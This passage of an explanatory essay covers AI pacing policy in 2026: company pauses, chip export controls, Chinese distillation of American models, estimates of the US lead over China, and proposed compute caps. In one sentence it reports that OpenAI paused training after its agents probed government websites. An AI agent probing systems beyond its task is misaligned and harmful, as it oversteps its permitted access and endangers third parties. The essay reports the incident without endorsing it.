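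A rule that bound every company would remove most of this penalty. If each company would willingly slow down as long as the others did, each needs only good evidence that the others have slowed. If some would rather keep going while others wait, the rule must also punish companies that break it. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by every company might let them slow down step by step, each matching the others, but any of them could still break away and restart the race.

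Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025. According to Rodriguez, the framework now says that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor's conduct justified this.

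OpenAI has nevertheless paused work more than once. In August it held up its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These cases show that a leading company can pause for a while, but OpenAI itself chose when to resume.

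### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic announced it had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

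Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, whereas Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic's nearest American rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of that lead, but less than a quarter of even a six-month lead over China. The most immediate pressure to keep going therefore comes from other American companies, and an American law could relieve it without China's agreement.

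Outsiders can't easily check the delay. They don't know exactly when the run would have started, and Anthropic announced the postponement on the last day of the month in which the run was due. The company can also use the waiting chips for experiments or to train existing models further. If its fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 11 per cent more chips after six weeks. That would shorten a 90-day run to about 81 days and recover nine of the 42 days lost.

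In June Anthropic had said that a pause would need a credible way for companies to show they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". The six-week delay is some evidence against that view, though it is a small sacrifice.

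Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes embedded evaluators as the main way to verify any promise to slow down. An evaluator with an employee's access could compare the old training schedule with the new one and check how the chips were used in between. Amodei thinks one company can embed evaluators on its own, but limits on the pace of progress require coordination across the industry. Some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

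A company that wants a binding rule should be lobbying for one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says he will make his legislative principles one of his top priorities. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws. He suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company to take a public position on it.

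### Chip controls as a ceiling on a rival

American export rules restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, and on 16 November 2026 the US government said it would tighten them, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The United States is imposing a limit on a competitor's compute, much as the victors of the First World War imposed one on Germany's army.

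The controls do not cap total compute, but they make it scarcer and more expensive. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 per cent more for compute than they would without the controls. Public reports suggest that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. These figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much computing power. The group expects the gap to stay about the same size, which means Chinese compute is still growing.

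Chinese companies also rent chips in other Asian countries, where the export rules have been harder to apply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models because it has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

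Distillation lets Chinese developers make up for some of the compute they lack. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that trains on another model's answers can acquire some of the same skills without repeating that training. For example, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

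Distillation attempts have grown quickly. In April, Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had linked more than 16 million exchanges to attempts by three Chinese companies, which used over 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

### Seven months behind, or thirteen

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, though the gap has been as small as four months and as large as 14. Other estimates are similar:

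| Estimate | How far China is behind |
|---|---|
| Hindustan Times, citing researchers | 3 to 6 months |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months |
| American and British governments, on Kimi K3's cyber skills | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average | 7 months |
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

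The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how far Chinese laboratories would lag behind American ones without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, it starts from the estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from added compute, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates from limited evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lag of about 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's average.

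The 13-month figure is plausible. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, so a 16-fold disadvantage equals a little over 12 months of growth. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it equals about ten months.

The share that the Institute attributes to distillation is less certain because it depends heavily on the compute ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months of lead:

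lead from compute in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Months that copying must explain if the real lag is 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7.5 months | 1.0 |
| 8× | 9.8 months | 3.3 |
| 16× | 13.0 months | 6.5 |
| 32× | 16.3 months | 9.8 |

The AI Futures Project uses a ratio of five. Its figure differs partly because it compares whole countries, which divide their chips among many companies and uses, while the Institute compares leading laboratories. Smuggled chips would also lower the true ratio if the Institute's count misses them. If the count missed half of China's computing power, the ratio would be eight, and distillation would explain about half as much of China's progress. Cutting off rented chips would instead raise the ratio, and China would fall further behind.

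Others also disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from copying. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Hindustan Times points out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and that much of China's progress is home-grown. But it also cites Saif Khan, a technology analyst, who agrees with the Institute and thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk thinks the benefit is larger than 6.5 months because Chinese companies also gain in other ways from following American ones. For instance, they can wait for training data to get cheaper or adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work.

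New defences against distillation may help to settle the question. Anthropic says early evidence shows they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If copying is worth half the lead, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months, but the United States tightened its chip rules during the same period, so it will be hard to separate the two effects. Some copying will also continue. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and when Claude writes software, the customer can see each edit and test even if Anthropic hides the model's reasoning.

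### If only American companies had a ceiling

A ceiling on research compute would shrink the American advantage, but by less than the cut in chips might suggest, because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. The Institute's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose companies in both countries now use 64 per cent of their compute for capabilities research, the share in Dean and Larsen's example, and only the Americans face a ceiling:

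| American ceiling on research share | Remaining advantage in research compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (64%) | 16× | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 15% | 3.8× | 6.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 10% | 2.5× | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 5% | 1.3× | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

These are months at today's pace of progress, and the lead would shrink to these levels gradually. The calculation also assumes that total compute in the two countries keeps growing at the same rate and that distillation continues to recover half the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. That fits a 15 per cent ceiling much better than a 5 per cent one, which would remove almost all of the lead.

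China might also slow down without meaning to, because its developers have less to learn from if American models improve more slowly. The Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

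The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely. This is longer than the present lag because, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the two figures measure different things. The lag is usually measured as the time since American models had the capability that Chinese models have now. Catch-up time is how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level, which depends on how fast China can advance with little new American work to follow.

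A year may be an overestimate, however. After a halt, Chinese companies could still distil the best American models already on sale, so distillation would stop helping them only as they approached the American level. Going beyond that level would be harder. The estimate also applies to a complete halt, but American companies under a ceiling would keep improving.

The Chinese government might also choose to slow down, because it has reasons to want AI to develop safely. The AI Futures Project lists this as one of several benefits of acting first, and thinks that experience with American rules could make a later agreement easier. If China did not follow, the United States could lift its limits. A cap on the share of compute used for research suits this plan, because companies would keep their chips and could quickly move them back to research.

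### The case that the lead would be lost

Opponents of slowing down argue that the American lead over China is too small to risk. Rodriguez reports in *China's AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei supports pacing but accepts a version of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because if they slowed any further, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

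Recursive self-improvement makes the argument stronger, because a Chinese laboratory that automated AI research first could turn a small lead into a large one before American companies got back to full speed. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones in writing software on their own, the skill most useful for automating research, so American companies would have the least room for delay in this area.

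The United States would also have to notice in time that China was catching up. The gap in released models has varied between four and 14 months, and a Chinese company could have an unreleased model that is better. American discoveries would continue to leak, too. Another Epoch AI study describes how ideas spread through gossip, job changes and public information, and notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

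But racing would not necessarily preserve the lead either. American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so China might get very capable systems soon after an American company built them. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses people. Anthropic's reasons for its six-week delay fit this view, since much of the work was to protect its models.

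Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would satisfy people who want a larger one before slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Some ways to widen the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research, are also things that pacing is meant to restrain. A government that wanted to use its lead to slow down would have to decide in advance how many months of it to give up.

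### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The White House opposes caps. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, which it uses for AI in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also rejected global regulation, but said the technology's bad elements needed careful management. The administration has relied on voluntary measures instead. An order Trump signed in June lets developers choose whether to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

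Some members of Congress want to go much further than a cap. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

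*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, might take some existing AI out of use. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower bar than "far more capable than people", and today's best models might meet it. A new department would supervise the destruction of systems that did.

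Republicans suffered losses in the November midterm elections, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Some regulation has support in both parties. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. But Trump could veto a cap, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A law requiring tests or audits therefore seems more likely in the next two years than a limit on compute.

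Talks with China have moved faster than legislation, but they concern risks and incidents. In September the two governments agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

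Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for AI to stay under human control. In the interview where he described the agreement, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

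The chip controls could make a shared ceiling harder to negotiate. By the Institute's ratio, a freeze at present levels would leave China's leading laboratories with about 6 per cent of the compute of their American rivals. Japan left the naval treaties over a much higher ratio, 60 per cent. China would probably demand a higher limit or access to more chips, but many American supporters of pacing want to keep the controls so that the United States has room to slow down. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
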